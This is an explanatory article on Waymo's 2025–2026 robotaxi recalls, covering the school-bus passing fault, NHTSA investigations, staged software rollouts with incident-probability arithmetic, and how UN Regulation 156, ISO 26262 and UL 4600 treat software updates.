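In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way.

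The fault came from combining two parts that each look harmless alone. A car should avoid blocking buses, and better predictions ought to make it safer. Once again, a sensible rule had taken priority over a more important one.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and found the first known incident, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the fault in October. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November but decided on a recall only on 2 December, when the affected cars already had the fix. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

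Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars kept passing school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it is considering happened after 17 November 2025, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

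These later incidents don't prove that the fix failed to correct the fault Waymo described. In the Austin case of 12 January, a remote agent made the mistake, and a change to the car's priorities could not have prevented it. There may be other causes too. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted 19 violations and Atlanta's schools counted six. Waymo linked only 12 citations to its software fault. The two counts cover different things, but the gap is a reason to check whether the recall was too narrow. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is also looking for the causes of the later incidents.

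Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is meaningful evidence of improvement, since police had issued 12 citations in about seven weeks the previous autumn. If that rate had continued, the chance of no citations in seven weeks of term would be about one in 160,000. But the reply suggests that citations continued for several months after the remedy was supposedly complete. Citations also depend on someone noticing and reporting the offence.

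### One correction for the whole fleet

A company can correct a fault in thousands of robotaxis much faster than a city could retrain thousands of drivers. When Waymo found that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, it applied an interim remedy to all affected vehicles on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But in May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

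Errors spread across a fleet just as fast. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet could have driven about 18 million miles with the school-bus fault between mid-September and 17 November 2025. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would need 1,500 years to cover that distance.

Companies can limit the damage by giving a new release to part of the fleet first. Suppose a fleet drives *M* miles a week, a share *f* of it gets the release for *t* weeks, and the release has a fault that causes λ incidents per mile on average. The expected number of incidents is λ*fMt*, and if they occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one is:

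P = 1 − e^(−λfMt)

The table assumes two million miles a week and one incident in every 100,000 miles.

| Share of the fleet | Trial length | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | 1 | 63% |
| 5% | 3 weeks | 3 | 95% |
| 20% | 1 week | 4 | 98% |
| 100% | 1 week | 20 | Over 99.9% |

A one-week trial on 5 per cent of the fleet would miss this fault more than a third of the time, but a three-week trial would usually catch it. The company also has to notice the incident, which is hard when there is no crash. If the release contains an urgent fix, a three-week trial leaves the other 95 per cent of the cars with the old fault for that time. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus fix and recorded its last linked citation on 14 November, during the installation.

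Even a good correction can surprise people who had learned the old behaviour. The June update made Waymo's cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. A driver used to following a Waymo at a steady speed might not have expected it to slow, particularly if the software had mistaken a few stray cones for roadworks. Waymo doesn't have to tell other drivers about such changes. A recall report might mention them, but few drivers read recall reports, and companies make many changes without filing one.

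The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned officers directing traffic at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, 13 days before filing. Updating first is clearly better for road users than waiting for the paperwork, but it changes the evidence before a regulator or anyone else outside the company has examined it, so Waymo needs to preserve the old software version and the data from the collision.

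### Reassessing changed software

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to know which version each vehicle is running and to assess every update before releasing it. If an update affects something that an authority approved, such as how the car changes lanes, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval first. Correcting the spelling on a passenger screen would not require one. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether an update needs approval, and the authority audits the process it uses to decide.

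The voluntary standards take a similar approach. ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change before they make it, and under UL 4600 the maker should update the safety case as the vehicle and its surroundings change. If a safety case relies on a test of an old prediction model, for example, the maker has to repeat the test or explain why the result still holds.

In the United States, new driving software, like a new car, needs no approval before release. Urgent fixes can therefore go out quickly, but the August 2025 release also reached Waymo's fleet without any public body examining it first. An approval authority might also have missed the fault, since it would probably have relied on Waymo's own tests.

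The school-bus fault shows why testing only the changed part is not enough. Waymo had altered the predictions, but the danger arose in an older feature that used them. Retraining an end-to-end planner makes testing harder still, because any part of the driving may change. The maker has to rerun the old scenarios as well as the new ones and look at individual results. An update that fixes 50 of 10,000 scenarios and breaks five scores better on average than the previous version, but the maker should not release it if all five involve stopped school buses.
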